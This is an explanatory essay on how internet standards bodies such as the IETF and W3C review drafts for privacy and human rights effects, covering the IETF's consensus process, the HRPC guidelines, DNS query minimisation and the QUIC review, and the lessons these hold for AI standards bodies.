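# Human rights and privacy review in internet standards, and its prospects in AI standards bodies

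## How technical standards are made and what a values review is

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together, or lets people judge them by the same requirements. A protocol is a standard that fixes the format and order of messages between machines. For instance, web browsers and web servers can communicate because both follow HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. Organisations called standards bodies write and approve standards.

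Some choices in a standard affect people who will never read it. For example, if every message from a phone contains the phone's permanent number, anyone who sees the messages can track its owner. Changing the number daily makes this harder. Since the 2010s, advocates and engineers have pressed the bodies that write internet standards to check their drafts for effects on privacy and human rights. A values review is a structured check of this kind. Other bodies are now writing standards for artificial intelligence, and the internet's experience is the nearest thing to a trial of values review for their work.

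### Why a widely used standard is hard to replace

The more people use a protocol, the more a newcomer gains by adopting it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how this network effect helped TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries internet traffic, against Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival of the 1980s. International committees designed OSI, and the European Community, national telephone administrations and IBM backed it. But the committees tried to finish the specifications before anyone had built working versions, and their compromises made the documents so complex that manufacturers struggled to build compatible products. Universities were already using TCP/IP, and by the early 1990s many OSI committees were arranging their own meetings and drafts by email sent over it.

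Upgrades to the internet's own protocols are a better test of network effects than OSI, because OSI's complexity also hurt it. The specification for HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, came out in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017. The certificates that HTTPS requires cost money, installation was difficult, and site owners lost little by not using it. HTTPS became widespread only after a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and simple, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites.

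A privacy flaw is therefore much easier to fix while a standard is still a draft. A reviewer who finds one at that stage has to persuade its authors to edit a document, but ten years later would have to persuade thousands of companies to change their products. The time for review may be even shorter in AI. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools, had over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after the AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers, though the comparison is inexact because an MCP server is only a lightweight program.

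### From draft to standard at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most core internet protocols. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The IETF reports over 7,000 active participants a year. They all take part as individuals, including those whose employers pay them to be there.

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may write. Its authors look for a working group to adopt it, and the group revises the text, mostly by email. When the group is satisfied, it recommends the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the panel of technical leaders that approves standards. The IESG accepts comments from anyone during a Last Call of at least two weeks, then approves the draft or sends it back. An approved draft joins the RFC series, the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its work, as a Proposed Standard.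 To reach the higher rank of Internet Standard, a specification needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the rules, sets out these steps. In July 2026 the IETF was still referring participants to the older documents that the draft would replace.

Working groups decide by rough consensus. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the chair should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. Suppose someone objects that protocol Y is cleaner than protocol X. Others reply that they already have a lot of working code similar to X, and that an untested design might leave products unable to communicate. If the chair judges that the group has really considered the objection and has a good reason to go ahead with X, the group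 has rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. The chair cannot declare rough consensus just because many people call the objection invalid, and an objector who gives up out of exhaustion does not count as agreeing. Chairs sometimes ask each side to hum to get a sense of the room. A formal vote would be hard to hold because the IETF has no members and therefore no list of voters.

Under this rule, one person with a privacy concern can oblige a working group to give a reasoned answer, but not to change the design. The chair also weighs the objection against the technical requirements of the work, so a concern about rights carries most weight once someone has restated it as a design flaw. An objector who thinks the group got it wrong can appeal, first to the IETF's technical leaders and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, its senior technical body. Working groups may not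 follow this process closely in practice. Resnick wrote the document because they were drifting toward majority rule.

Publishing an RFC does not oblige anyone to follow it. The IETF says that "in no way does the IETF control, or even patrol, the Internet." Software developers and network operators adopt an RFC if they find it useful.

### Who decides and who pays

The IETF is the main example of an open engineering body. Its working groups make most technical decisions, and a committee of ten randomly selected contributors appoints most of the leaders above them. Taking part by email is free, and remote participants can have the meeting fee waived without giving a reason. IETF Administration LLC (2026), the IETF's legal and financial arm, budgeted revenue of $14.0 million for 2026, including $4.6 million from meetings. The largest contributor is the Internet Society, the non-profit organisation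 to which the IETF belongs; the LLC's *Statement of Activity* records $7.3 million in cash from it in 2025. These figures exclude the biggest cost, which is people's time. Technology companies can afford to employ engineers who work on standards full-time, but few others can.

In a membership consortium, organisations pay to be members. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, is one example. Its *Membership Fees* lists annual fees of $1,905 for a small company in India, $7,900 for a US non-profit and €59,500 for a large French company. Each member organisation has one representative on an Advisory Committee, according to W3C's *Process Document* (2023). Members review proposals for new working groups and, near the end of the process, the specifications. Formal objections go to a council made up of two standing boards and the chief executive. In 2023 the council took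 over the job of deciding objections from Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, and it has upheld some and overruled others. Once a specification is finished, browser makers choose whether to implement it.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation that has housed MCP since December 2025, is also a consortium, and companies get seats on its governing board according to the membership tier they buy. Bucknall and colleagues use a classification that groups the IETF with the AAIF because both are industry-led and neither has government recognition. That grouping is reasonable, but the two differ greatly in who can participate, which matters more to a would-be reviewer.

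Consortia can act fast on a social concern when their members stand to gain. Shah and Kesan (2001), in *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*, describe the Platform for Internet Content Selection, a W3C system for labelling web pages so that software could block unsuitable ones. The US Congress was considering a law against indecent material online, and W3C's members wanted to avoid regulation. W3C began planning in August 1995 and released specifications for public review by November. The design helped the industry fend off regulation, but Shah and Kesan found that it gave nobody a lasting economic reason to use the labels.

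Among the formal standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are made up of national standards organisations. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members include governments. ITU's *Comparative study* (2025), which drew on documents and on discussions with staff and experts at several of these organisations, describes many standards processes as effectively "pay-to-play" because membership fees and travel costs favour well-resourced companies. CEN and CENELEC partly offset this by letting EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms comment on drafts.

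The link to law is strongest in Europe. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard. Once that standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is legally presumed to comply. A company may still prove compliance another way, but it has to make the case itself, so these standards are less voluntary in practice than the IETF's. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, is writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

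### Four features of a values review

Values reviews differ in who asks the questions and at what stage, whether a standard's authors must answer, and whether a bad answer can stop the work. A review can ask thorough questions and still have little power to require answers or stop the work.

The IETF requires standards writers to address security but not human rights. Every IETF specification must include a section on security considerations, as the ITU study notes. The IESG can withhold approval if it finds that section poor. The human rights questions come from Human Rights Protocol Considerations (HRPC), a group within the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart. HRPC's guidance, most recently published in RFC 9620, is not binding, so a draft can move forward whether or not its authors answer the questions.

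In late 2025, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, was preparing a procedure for checking whether its work is likely to affect human rights. Participants would ask this when they approve a new project, when the draft is mature, and just before publication. If the answer is yes, the procedure recommends consulting experts. The first check comes early, while changes are still easy to make. But consultation is only recommended, and the proposal as ITU describes it includes no power to halt a standard.

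The ITU study found that some technical experts regard human rights language as "too political", and it warns that clumsy handling could slow or block standards work. A reviewer who can stop a draft will probably meet more of this resistance than one who can only advise. If the review is instead a mandatory question, authors can answer it with boilerplate. Which arrangement works better in practice is an empirical question.

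### Five stages of survival

A good review is only one step in protecting a value. A commitment to that value survives if the standards body states it, reviews drafts against it and writes it into the specification, if makers deploy it, and if both keep it when it becomes a burden.

A hypothetical standard for electronic locks in rented flats shows how a commitment can be stated, reviewed, specified, deployed and kept. The standards body states in its charter that landlords will not be able to use the locks to track their tenants' movements. A reviewer checks the draft against that commitment and finds that each unlocking message contains the permanent number of the tenant's phone. The drafters then specify a number that changes every day, and lock makers deploy products that use it. Three years later, a property company offers to buy a million locks if the permanent number is restored. The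 commitment is kept if the standards body and the lock makers refuse.

Commitments to human rights and privacy can fail at different stages. ETSI's statement of values mentions human rights, but as of late 2025 its drafting rules did not, so the commitment had not moved beyond the statement. An early privacy commitment for the web got as far as a published standard. Cookies are small records that let a website recognise a returning visitor. Third-party cookies come from another company, typically an advertising firm that wants to recognise the same person across many sites. In its 2000 cookie standard, the IETF told browser makers to refuse third-party cookies by default. Shah and Kesan found that a year later the latest Netscape and Microsoft browsers still accepted them by default, which someone reading only the standard would not have known. Advertising companies had worked to secure that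 outcome.

Tracing a commitment through all five stages requires several kinds of evidence, because each kind misses something. Whether a standard can embody a value at all is partly a theoretical question.

| Question | Evidence that suits it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the body state the value and review drafts against it? | Charters, guidelines, review records, mailing lists | Whether the review changed anything |
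| Did the specification change? | Successive drafts and the published text | Whether products follow it |
| Did the protection reach users? | Measurements of browsers, websites and network traffic | Why makers adopted or ignored it |
| Why did engineers accept or resist a review? | Fieldwork, interviews and experiments | How far the findings apply elsewhere |
| Who was able to take part? | Surveys and counts of authors and attendees | Whether the people present had influence |
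| Did the commitment last once it became costly? | Case histories that span years | Whether another body would hold out too |

Outsiders can also find much more evidence about the IETF than about many other standards processes. The IETF publishes its drafts, mailing lists, attendance lists and minutes, so an outsider can reconstruct an argument from twenty years ago almost message by message. Many other standards processes restrict access to their working documents, according to the ITU.

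## Whether a technical standard can carry a value, in theory

A values review is worth doing only if the wording of a standard can affect people's rights, and many engineers doubt that it can. *The Design of the Internet's Architecture by the Internet Engineering Task Force* (Cath and Floridi, 2016) quotes an engineer's joke about IETF colleagues who want their protocols to be neutral between uses. In the joke, no ethical engineer would write a procedure called "destroy Baghdad". The engineer would write "destroy city" and supply Baghdad as a parameter. Making the city a parameter does not make the procedure neutral, because someone still chose to write a procedure for destroying cities.

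Other engineers reject the idea that technology is neutral. In *Notes on networking standards and politics*, HRPC co-founder ten Oever (2019) sorted the community's views into five positions, from "technology is value neutral" to "protocols are inherently political", drawing on 39 interviews, mailing-list exchanges and meetings. HRPC's members disagreed about whether protocols are always political or only in some cases.

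The idea of an affordance, a possibility that a technology opens to people, lies between those two extremes. As ten Oever defines it, an affordance invites some kinds of behaviour without forcing them. A park bench with an armrest in the middle invites sitting and discourages sleeping. A determined person can still sleep on it, and the city's laws on rough sleeping also affect whether people do.

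### The case for weighing rights during design

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code* (2006) that computer code constrains behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Laura DeNardis, who studies internet governance, makes a related point about standards. In a passage that Cath and Floridi quote, DeNardis writes that decisions within protocols "embed values and reflect the socioeconomic and political interests of protocol developers". Cath and Floridi build on this work to argue that the IETF has a moral duty:

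1. People increasingly depend on the internet to exercise rights such as free expression, access to information and assembly.
2. IETF protocols largely determine how people connect, and to what.
3. The IETF has already protected some rights through its work, such as privacy after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013.
4. Because its protocols work worldwide, the IETF can no longer pick which rights to protect. It should follow the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a whole.

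The first two steps give standards writers a good reason to consider the effects of what they write. The fourth step requires much more, and the third does not support it. For instance, the Declaration includes a right to marry, which a routing protocol is unlikely to affect. A duty to check each draft for the rights it might affect would be easier to defend.

Cath and Floridi recommend "responsibility-by-design", meaning procedures that make engineers consider and document possible harms. They contrast this with two older proposals. Clark and colleagues (2005) wanted designs that allow different outcomes in different places, because rigid ones break under pressure. Brown and colleagues (2010) wanted engineers to build universal values into the architecture from the start.

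Advocates have a legal reason to raise rights concerns early. Land (2013) discusses design choices that affect human rights without themselves violating human rights law. A court may have nothing to rule on in such a case, so advocates who wait for a violation may never get a hearing.

Cath and Floridi also studied how values get into protocols, using documents, observation and 30 interviews from 2015. They found that a value gets in only if it has a clear technical justification, meets no strong commercial or political resistance, and fits the IETF's idea of the internet as an open network whose main purpose is connection. If they are right, reviewers should succeed when they ask for something, such as encryption, that also makes the network more trustworthy, and fail when a powerful company or government would lose from the change.

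One of their own examples fits the first condition poorly. HTTP status code 451 signals to a browser that a page is unavailable for legal reasons, such as censorship. At a 2015 meeting in Dallas, engineers argued over whether software could do anything with this information or whether the code was "political theatre". The code's value to civil society groups that track censorship helped its case. Nobody objected outright, and the IESG approved it that December. So a weak technical justification may be enough when opposition is weak. The code also works only if whoever blocks the page chooses to send it, and critics of the whole approach object to this kind of dependence.

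### The charge of technological determinism

In *Requiem for a Dream* (2019), Mueller and Badiei challenge the idea that internet architecture can secure human rights. They write that rights are "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment, not a simple matter of technical ...". Cath, in *The Technology We Choose to Create*, summarises their criticism as a charge of technological determinism, the view that a technology's design determines its social effects.

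Their reasoning can be reconstructed as follows. People enjoy a right in practice when institutions such as courts, legislatures and companies respect it. A new protocol does not make those institutions respect the right, and they have a large say in how the protocol is used, so a standard cannot secure a right by itself. For example, encrypting a message on its way to an email provider does not stop a government from ordering the provider to hand it over.

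Farzaneh Badiei and Bradley Fidler brought a similar argument to HRPC itself in a draft called *Political Values in Technical Systems*. APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, published the abstract before HRPC's March 2019 meeting. Badiei and Fidler criticize "Values in Design", which they describe as a framework calling for protocols that further human rights by themselves. They argue that nobody can encode human rights in a technical system so that the values hold in every social context.

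They presented three historical cases, which the minutes, IETF's *HRPC Meeting 28 March 2019* (2019), summarise briefly:

- The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is how networks tell each other where they can deliver traffic. The internet became locked into this one protocol, which had political effects.
- The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. People attached very different values and objectives to it from one decade to the next.
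- Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, the basic format for internet traffic, made the internet decentralised.

Badiei and Fidler concluded that people can analyse a protocol's political impact only after its design is finished, and Fidler said that considering politics during development was a poor use of time. The DNS case supports their argument most strongly. If one design served different ends every ten years, a reviewer of the original draft could hardly have predicted them. The Internet Protocol case seems to count against their argument, because decentralisation is a large and lasting effect of its design.

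Several people at the meeting objected. Gurshabad Grover, a researcher who was editing HRPC's guidelines, agreed that nobody can foresee a protocol's entire impact but asked whether that made the attempt pointless. Ted Lemon, another participant, said that engineers had anticipated problems such as Facebook's and Google's business models well in advance. Ten Oever asked whether Badiei and Fidler felt the same way about security and privacy reviews. They answered, "we understand those very well".

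The harm from a security flaw also depends on who exploits it and what the law does about them, yet the IETF requires authors to consider security before publication. If the only difference is that engineers understand security better, then human rights reviews need better methods, but that answer is no reason to reject them in principle. Fidler said at the same meeting that RFC 8280, HRPC's first set of guidelines, had great goals but needed better methods.

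It is also unclear who holds the view that the critics attack. The engineer Brian Carpenter reviewed Badiei and Fidler's 2021 article on the subject in *A paper* (2021), a post to a mailing list about internet history. He called it an "utterly ridiculous assumption" that engineers could design protocols whose use would necessarily and durably promote human rights, but he could not see how anyone could accuse Lessig or DeNardis of assuming it. Carpenter agreed with the article's overall conclusion and considers human rights a societal problem, so he was not defending HRPC. HRPC does not hold the determinist view either, at least in its later work. Its draft guidance, the IETF's *Guidelines for HRPC* (2023), says that "the impact of a protocol cannot solely be deduced from its design" and that reviewers should also study how the protocol is used.

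In *A paper*, a reply on the same list, Sullivan (2021) defended the article on narrower grounds. Sullivan, who disclosed a personal relationship with one of the article's authors, accepted that some protocols may have politics built in, but argued that the historical record does not support the further claim that all protocols are inherently political and that engineers must design them to promote certain values. This is a fair objection to a full human rights review of every draft, but a short screening question, like the one ETSI was preparing, would largely meet it.

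Even without the extreme claims, the two sides disagree about how much a reviewer can foresee and how much difference a design makes once people are using it. If Mueller and Badiei are right, the same protocol should have very different effects under different laws and business models, and written protections should fail when powerful companies find them inconvenient. Browser makers ignored the privacy default in the cookie standard of 2000, which fits this view. But that protection never reached users, so the case is little evidence of what a deployed one can do. If design matters too, changing a widely deployed protocol should alter what people can do, or what others can learn about them, even where the law stays the same.

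### Engineers' culture as a separate explanation

Cath thinks that supporters and critics of human rights work in the IETF have paid too little attention to the engineers' culture. Cath is an anthropologist and a co-author of RFC 8280, so this is partly an insider's account. Cath concludes from interviews and fieldwork that many engineers believe in "protocol non-prescriptiveness", the idea that the IETF offers protocols anyone may use or ignore and should not prescribe how people use them. Advocates want protocols that protect rights, so engineers see a human rights review as an attempt to dictate an outcome, and many resist it even if the proposed change would be harmless.

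Cath mostly addresses why rights rarely get into a specification, while Mueller and Badiei focus more on whether a specification can secure them. Both could be right. Cath does take a position on one point in the older dispute, arguing that the engineers' refusal is a choice, since nothing about standards makes them technically incompatible with human rights.

The IETF already requires a lot of its own authors, including a security section, so a reluctance to be prescriptive can't fully explain the resistance to human rights review. Money may explain some of it. In a summary published by the Ford Foundation, ten Oever notes that human rights have not been the top priority for companies, though he also describes a dismissive culture.

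To separate the effects of culture and commercial interest, researchers could compare two requests for the same design change, one presented as a human rights demand and the other as an engineering problem. Cath's account implies that engineers will be more receptive to the engineering request. The IETF's reaction to Snowden is consistent with this, since the IETF treated mass surveillance as a technical attack on the network and then acted. If both requests fail whenever a large company stands to lose money, commercial interest is the better explanation.

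### Whether standards committees should interpret rights

Even if a standard can carry a value, it does not follow that a standards committee should choose the value or decide what it means. Cath and Floridi report Lessig's view that when technology constrains people's behaviour, the process behind it needs legitimacy from those people. Nobody elects the IETF. Countries also interpret the Universal Declaration differently, while a protocol has to work the same way everywhere. If one country protects anonymous political speech and another requires speakers to give their names, a protocol that makes anonymity easy favours the first country's interpretation in both places.

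Even the choice of which rights to review is a judgement. In the same thread as Carpenter, the engineer John Levine complained that HRPC concentrated on expression and anonymity and neglected attacks on reputation and the arbitrary loss of property, though the Declaration covers both.

A committee that refuses to discuss rights still affects them, because the protocol it publishes will make anonymity, for example, easier or harder. Cath and Floridi describe the IETF as stuck because it lacks the legitimacy to protect human rights but has already made decisions that do so. Governments have not always supplied the missing oversight. Sylvain (2010), in *Internet Governance and Democratic Legitimacy*, observed that policymakers and legal scholars generally put engineering principles such as decentralisation and interoperability above all others.

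The objection is stronger in the EU, where harmonised standards carry legal weight. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standardisation is arguably where the AI Act's real rule-making would occur. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that the European standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. The Act requires, for instance, that the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system be "acceptable". Whoever turns that word into a test has to decide how much harm people should put up with. If a standards committee decides this badly, voters cannot remove it as they could remove legislators.

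Defenders of standards reply that nobody can apply such a law without technical detail. Cath and Floridi explain that the detail is missing because policymakers define rights broadly to keep everyone in agreement, while engineers need narrow definitions so that machines can work together. If the law only requires a company selling software that sorts job applications to avoid discrimination, the company does not know what to measure or how large a gap between men and women is too large. For the same reason, an inspector would struggle to show that the company had broken the law.

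This reply shows that someone must write the detail, but not that a standards committee must write all of it. A legislature or regulator could set the permitted gap and leave the measurement to engineers. But the choice of measurement can be just as contentious. Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants are qualified for a job. Software that made no mistakes would select 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Software that selected both at the same rate would have to reject some qualified men, accept some unqualified women, or both. A committee that chooses between equal selection rates and equal error rates is therefore taking a position on what equality means. A public authority could make that choice too, and leave engineers to specify the test data and procedures. The AI Act allows something like this by letting the European Commission write its own common specifications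 when suitable standards are not available.

### What theory cannot settle

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller asks whether claims about values in technology are factual or only figures of speech. "This protocol is political" could be either, but "A phone that changes its number every day is harder to track" is factual, and someone can test it by trying to track the phone.

Much of the determinism dispute is factual in this sense, but the participants have argued it from a handful of cases, such as DNS and status code 451. A few cases can show that a standard sometimes affects a right, or that its designers sometimes fail to foresee what happens later, but not how often either occurs or whether reviewers find more real problems than imaginary ones. Levine described a human rights review of a method for sending credentials, such as those a chartered bank might use to register for a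 banking service. He said the reviewers mistook it for a mandatory way for oppressive governments to track their citizens. One would need to look at many reviews to know whether that was typical.

Evidence of this kind will not settle who ought to interpret a right, which is partly a question about democracy. But facts about who could take part are relevant, because a committee's interpretation is much harder to defend if the people it affects had no realistic way to do so.

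## What privacy and human rights reviews ask of engineers

Since 1993, every RFC has had to include a section on security. Guidelines on privacy followed in 2013, and guidelines on human rights in 2017 and 2024. All of them list things for authors to consider, but only the security rule requires authors to write anything down.

### The compulsory security section

RFC 1543, a style guide, required RFCs to include a security section but gave no advice on what it should contain. In *Reviewing for Privacy in Internet and Web Standard-Setting*, Doty (2015) counted how many standards documents mentioned security and privacy. After the requirement came in, nearly every RFC mentioned security. Mentions of privacy, which no rule required, levelled off at about a fifth of RFCs. At W3C, which required neither section, about 35% of documents mentioned security and 20% mentioned privacy. The IETF's rule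 is the most likely reason that RFCs mention security more often, since the two bodies mention privacy about equally often despite writing different kinds of standards.

Mentioning a topic takes an author very little effort. Rabkin, whom Doty cites, examined 20 RFCs from 1996 and found that only three discussed security in any substance. In 2003 the IETF published detailed guidance, RFC 3552, whose abstract describes the earlier sections as "relatively weak". Many sections have since become longer. Participants told Doty that scrutiny by other people contributed a lot to this. Volunteers in a Security Directorate review drafts, and the security specialists on the IESG can hold a document back. One participant recalled that free lunches had attracted the first volunteers. Security was also becoming a profession, so more participants knew what a good section looked like. The compulsory heading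 had little effect for about ten years, until there were people with the skill and authority to enforce it.

Reviewers sometimes treated privacy as part of security. *HTTP Cookies*, a history of the cookie standards, recounts that the IESG did so and pressed for stricter safeguards than the working group would accept. That disagreement caused the longest delays in standardising cookies. The IESG could therefore push hard for privacy before any privacy guidelines existed, although browser makers later ignored the default that the process produced.

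### Privacy guidance without a requirement

In December 2010 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) held a privacy workshop with W3C and others. *Report from the Internet Privacy Workshop* (Cooper, 2012) lists the workshop's proposals, including more written guidance and a directorate to review drafts for privacy. The IAB published the guidance in July 2013 as RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*. It describes threats to privacy and ways to reduce them, and includes a checklist of questions for designers.

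RFC 6973 is an informational document that has the IAB's consensus but is not a standard. One of its authors, Tschofenig (2014), described it as guidance and "not a mandate". Under the RFC, whether a document needs a privacy section depends on its subject. The IETF's *Lessons from RFC 6973*, a later presentation to HRPC by people who had worked on the RFC, lists the choice not to require a section among several "hard-fought" decisions. They had also decided not to define privacy, prohibit anything or adopt a particular legal framework.

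The same presentation reports that the IETF could not keep the privacy directorate going and that authors "only occasionally used" the checklist. The attention a draft's privacy problems received still depended heavily on which authors, reviewers and area directors were involved. The presenters also saw more awareness of privacy among designers and more deployment of privacy-friendly protocols, but they gave no counts. The timing also makes it hard to attribute these changes to the guidance, because the first stories based on Snowden's documents appeared in June 2013, a month before RFC 6973. The presenters' admission that the checklist was little used is more convincing, since they had reason to wish otherwise.

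### How RFC 8280 turned rights into questions

HRPC began as a research project in October 2014. Its members screened the film *Net of Rights* at an IETF meeting in November 2015, and the IRTF chartered the group a month later, according to the IRTF's July 2026 slides, *HRPC @ IETF 126 Vienna*. HRPC published its first guidelines in October 2017 as RFC 8280.

| Document | Issued by | Standing | What authors must do |
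|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 1543 on format (1993) | RFC Editor, who publishes the series | Publication rule | Include a security section |
| RFC 3552 on security (2003) | IETF | Best current practice | Write that section with the guidance in mind |
| RFC 6973 on privacy (2013) | IAB | Informational | Nothing |
| RFC 8280 on human rights (2017) | HRPC, within the IRTF | Informational research | Nothing |
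| RFC 9620 on human rights (2024) | HRPC, within the IRTF | Informational research | Nothing |

RFC 8280 sets out how HRPC got from human rights law to questions an engineer could answer. As ten Oever and Cath (2017), in *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, explain it, the group worked in four steps:

1. HRPC listed protocols that seemed to help or hinder free expression and association. It drew on RFCs, mailing lists, observation of working groups and more than 30 interviews with IETF participants.
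2. It picked out technical concepts that came up often in the documents for those protocols, such as connectivity, and defined them in a glossary.
3. It matched the concepts to rights. Freedom of expression, for instance, has eight enabling concepts, including privacy, censorship resistance and open standards.
4. It wrote questions for each concept. One of the questions on privacy is "Could your protocol improve data minimization?"

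The list for freedom of expression includes privacy because people who fear surveillance may censor themselves. An engineer can answer the question about data minimisation without discussing free expression, or even believing that protocols are related to it. This is useful in an organisation where, as Cath and Floridi found, a value usually needs a technical justification to get into a protocol.

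The method also limits what a review can find. HRPC started from protocols linked to expression and association and took its concepts from the engineers' own documents, so its questions were unlikely to cover a right that those documents had no terms for. This may be why John Levine found the group's choice of rights too narrow. The table that matches concepts to rights lists even privacy as a concept that supports other rights, and has no row for a right to privacy.

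The people who presented the lessons of RFC 6973 had advised HRPC to take one area at a time and leave out well-covered subjects such as security, privacy and internationalisation, but RFC 8280 has questions under 19 headings, including those three. HRPC did follow their advice to use specific examples, and RFC 8280 discusses the effects of DNS, HTTP and other protocols at length.

RFC 8280 warns against judging a protocol by its design alone, and the group took no position on whether building rights into protocols is wise or even feasible. The guidelines also provide no way to settle conflicts between rights. If a design helps free expression but harms privacy, engineers should document both effects, but they have to decide for themselves which matters more.

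### What changed in RFC 9620

Grover and ten Oever's *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620) replaced the questionnaire in September 2024. It keeps the basic format of a question, an explanation, an example and a list of affected rights, but leaves out most of the research behind the first version.

There are now 21 headings. Anonymity and pseudonymity now share one, while intermediaries, remedy and miscellaneous consequences have their own. The right to privacy now appears in the list of rights that a protocol can harm or help. Some questions are also more precise. For identifiers, such as the permanent phone number in a smart lock's messages, the questions include "Are these identifiers persistent?" and whether a user can reset them without breaking the protocol.

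The 2017 guidelines included the question, "Does your protocol make decisions based on the payload of the packet?" The payload is the content being carried, so a protocol that ignored it would pass. Under the 2024 version, reviewers must check whether a protocol leaves anything readable that someone else could use to treat traffic differently. For example, a protocol might ignore content but label each packet as video, which would allow a network operator to slow video down. Reviewers now have to consider the companies and governments that will use a protocol, which partly answers Mueller and Badiei's objection that institutions matter more than design.

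The question under the remedy heading is whether a protocol can help an injured person obtain a remedy without disproportionate harm to other people's rights. For example, someone defamed by an anonymous message might want the protocol to reveal the sender. The explanation below the question is less neutral. It concludes that enabling this kind of attribution to individuals is "most likely not consistent with human rights", because it would expose every other user too. This may well be right, but it is a judgement between two rights, and the document elsewhere declines to recommend how to balance rights against other design goals.

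RFC 9620 also describes five ways to conduct a review, which reviewers often combine. They can go through the questionnaire, read a draft closely for likely effects, interview experts, interview the people affected, or study the protocol in use. Grover and ten Oever note that a review as late as Last Call is less likely to bring significant changes. But reviewers learn the most from user interviews and studies of running code after deployment, when makers are least willing to change anything. A reviewer of an early draft has to rely mainly on reading and expert opinion, which require the kind of foresight that Badiei and Fidler doubted.

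### A worked example: looking up a domain name

A DNS lookup shows what a good question can uncover. Suppose that someone's phone needs the address of depression.example.org. The phone asks a resolver, a server that finds addresses on its behalf and often belongs to the internet provider. If the resolver has no earlier answers stored, it works through the name from right to left:

1. It asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for .org.
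2. It asks a .org server, which refers it to the server for example.org.
3. It asks the example.org server, which supplies the address.

Traditionally, the resolver sent the full name at every step. Under confidentiality, RFC 9620 asks about any information a protocol exposes, "what does it reveal to each protocol entity". To answer this for DNS, a reviewer has to list the servers and write down what each one receives. All four receive a query showing that someone wants depression.example.org.

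The reviewer can then compare what each server learns with what it needs. The resolver needs the full name because the phone has asked it to find that address, and the example.org server needs it because it holds the answer. But the root server only needs to know that the name ends in .org, and the .org server only needs to know that it ends in example.org. The next question in RFC 9620 is what options implementers have for limiting what they share with each party. One good option is query name minimisation, in which the resolver sends each server only the part of the name it needs. The IETF published this technique as an experiment in RFC 7816 in 2016 and as a proposed standard in RFC 9156 in 2021.

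| Server | What it learns traditionally | What it learns with minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | depression.example.org | depression.example.org |
| Root server | depression.example.org | org |
| .org server | depression.example.org | example.org |
| example.org server | depression.example.org | depression.example.org |
| **Servers that learn the full name** | **4** | **2** |

The gain is often smaller in practice because resolvers store earlier answers. If a resolver has stored the location of the .org servers, it skips the root, and minimisation cuts the number of servers that receive the full name, including the resolver, from three to two. If it has also stored the location of the example.org server, the number is two with or without minimisation. The other servers usually receive the resolver's address, not the phone's, so the leak matters most when a resolver serves only one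 household or a small organisation.

Minimisation also doesn't hide the name from the resolver, or from anyone who can read the message between the phone and the resolver. Encryption can hide the message in transit, but the resolver still has to read it. In RFC 8280, ten Oever and Cath's examination of DNS concentrated on encryption, authentication, and the seizure and blocking of names. They also warned that users who switch resolvers to escape blocking may end up concentrated on a few large commercial services. A reviewer who stopped after the confidentiality question could easily miss this risk, because the same number of servers would see each name, even though one company would see the names that millions of people looked up.

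This review is a reconstruction with hindsight. RFC 7816 came out before either of HRPC's guidelines, so they cannot have prompted it. RFC 6973 is more likely to have done so, since RFC 7816 cites its principle that sending out less data causes fewer privacy problems. The citation shows that the author knew the guidance and expected it to help the case, but not whether the IETF would have shortened the queries anyway, since Snowden's disclosures had given engineers plenty of other reasons to do so.

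### A completed review: QUIC

HRPC participants have also reviewed drafts. Their fullest review covers QUIC, a protocol for fast encrypted connections that Google developed and brought to the IETF in 2015. The review applied the method in RFC 8280, though ITU's 2025 study refers to a "QUICHR methodology", a name that comes from the review's filename.

For *QUIC Human Rights Review*, Martini and ten Oever (2018) chose three drafts that were active on 7 June 2018 and used the guidelines to prepare interview questions. They interviewed seven of the working group's chairs and document authors at an IETF meeting that July. They also followed the group's later discussions, because the group was changing details unusually fast.

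The reviewers' verdict on QUIC was mostly favourable. It encrypts connections by default and works better than older protocols on slow or unreliable networks. The reviewers cited Google figures showing that pages loaded 8% faster on average worldwide and up to 13% faster in regions with longer delays. They also pointed out that encryption would make it harder for the owner of an internet-connected device to see what data the device was sending to other companies, a drawback that privacy advocates might overlook.

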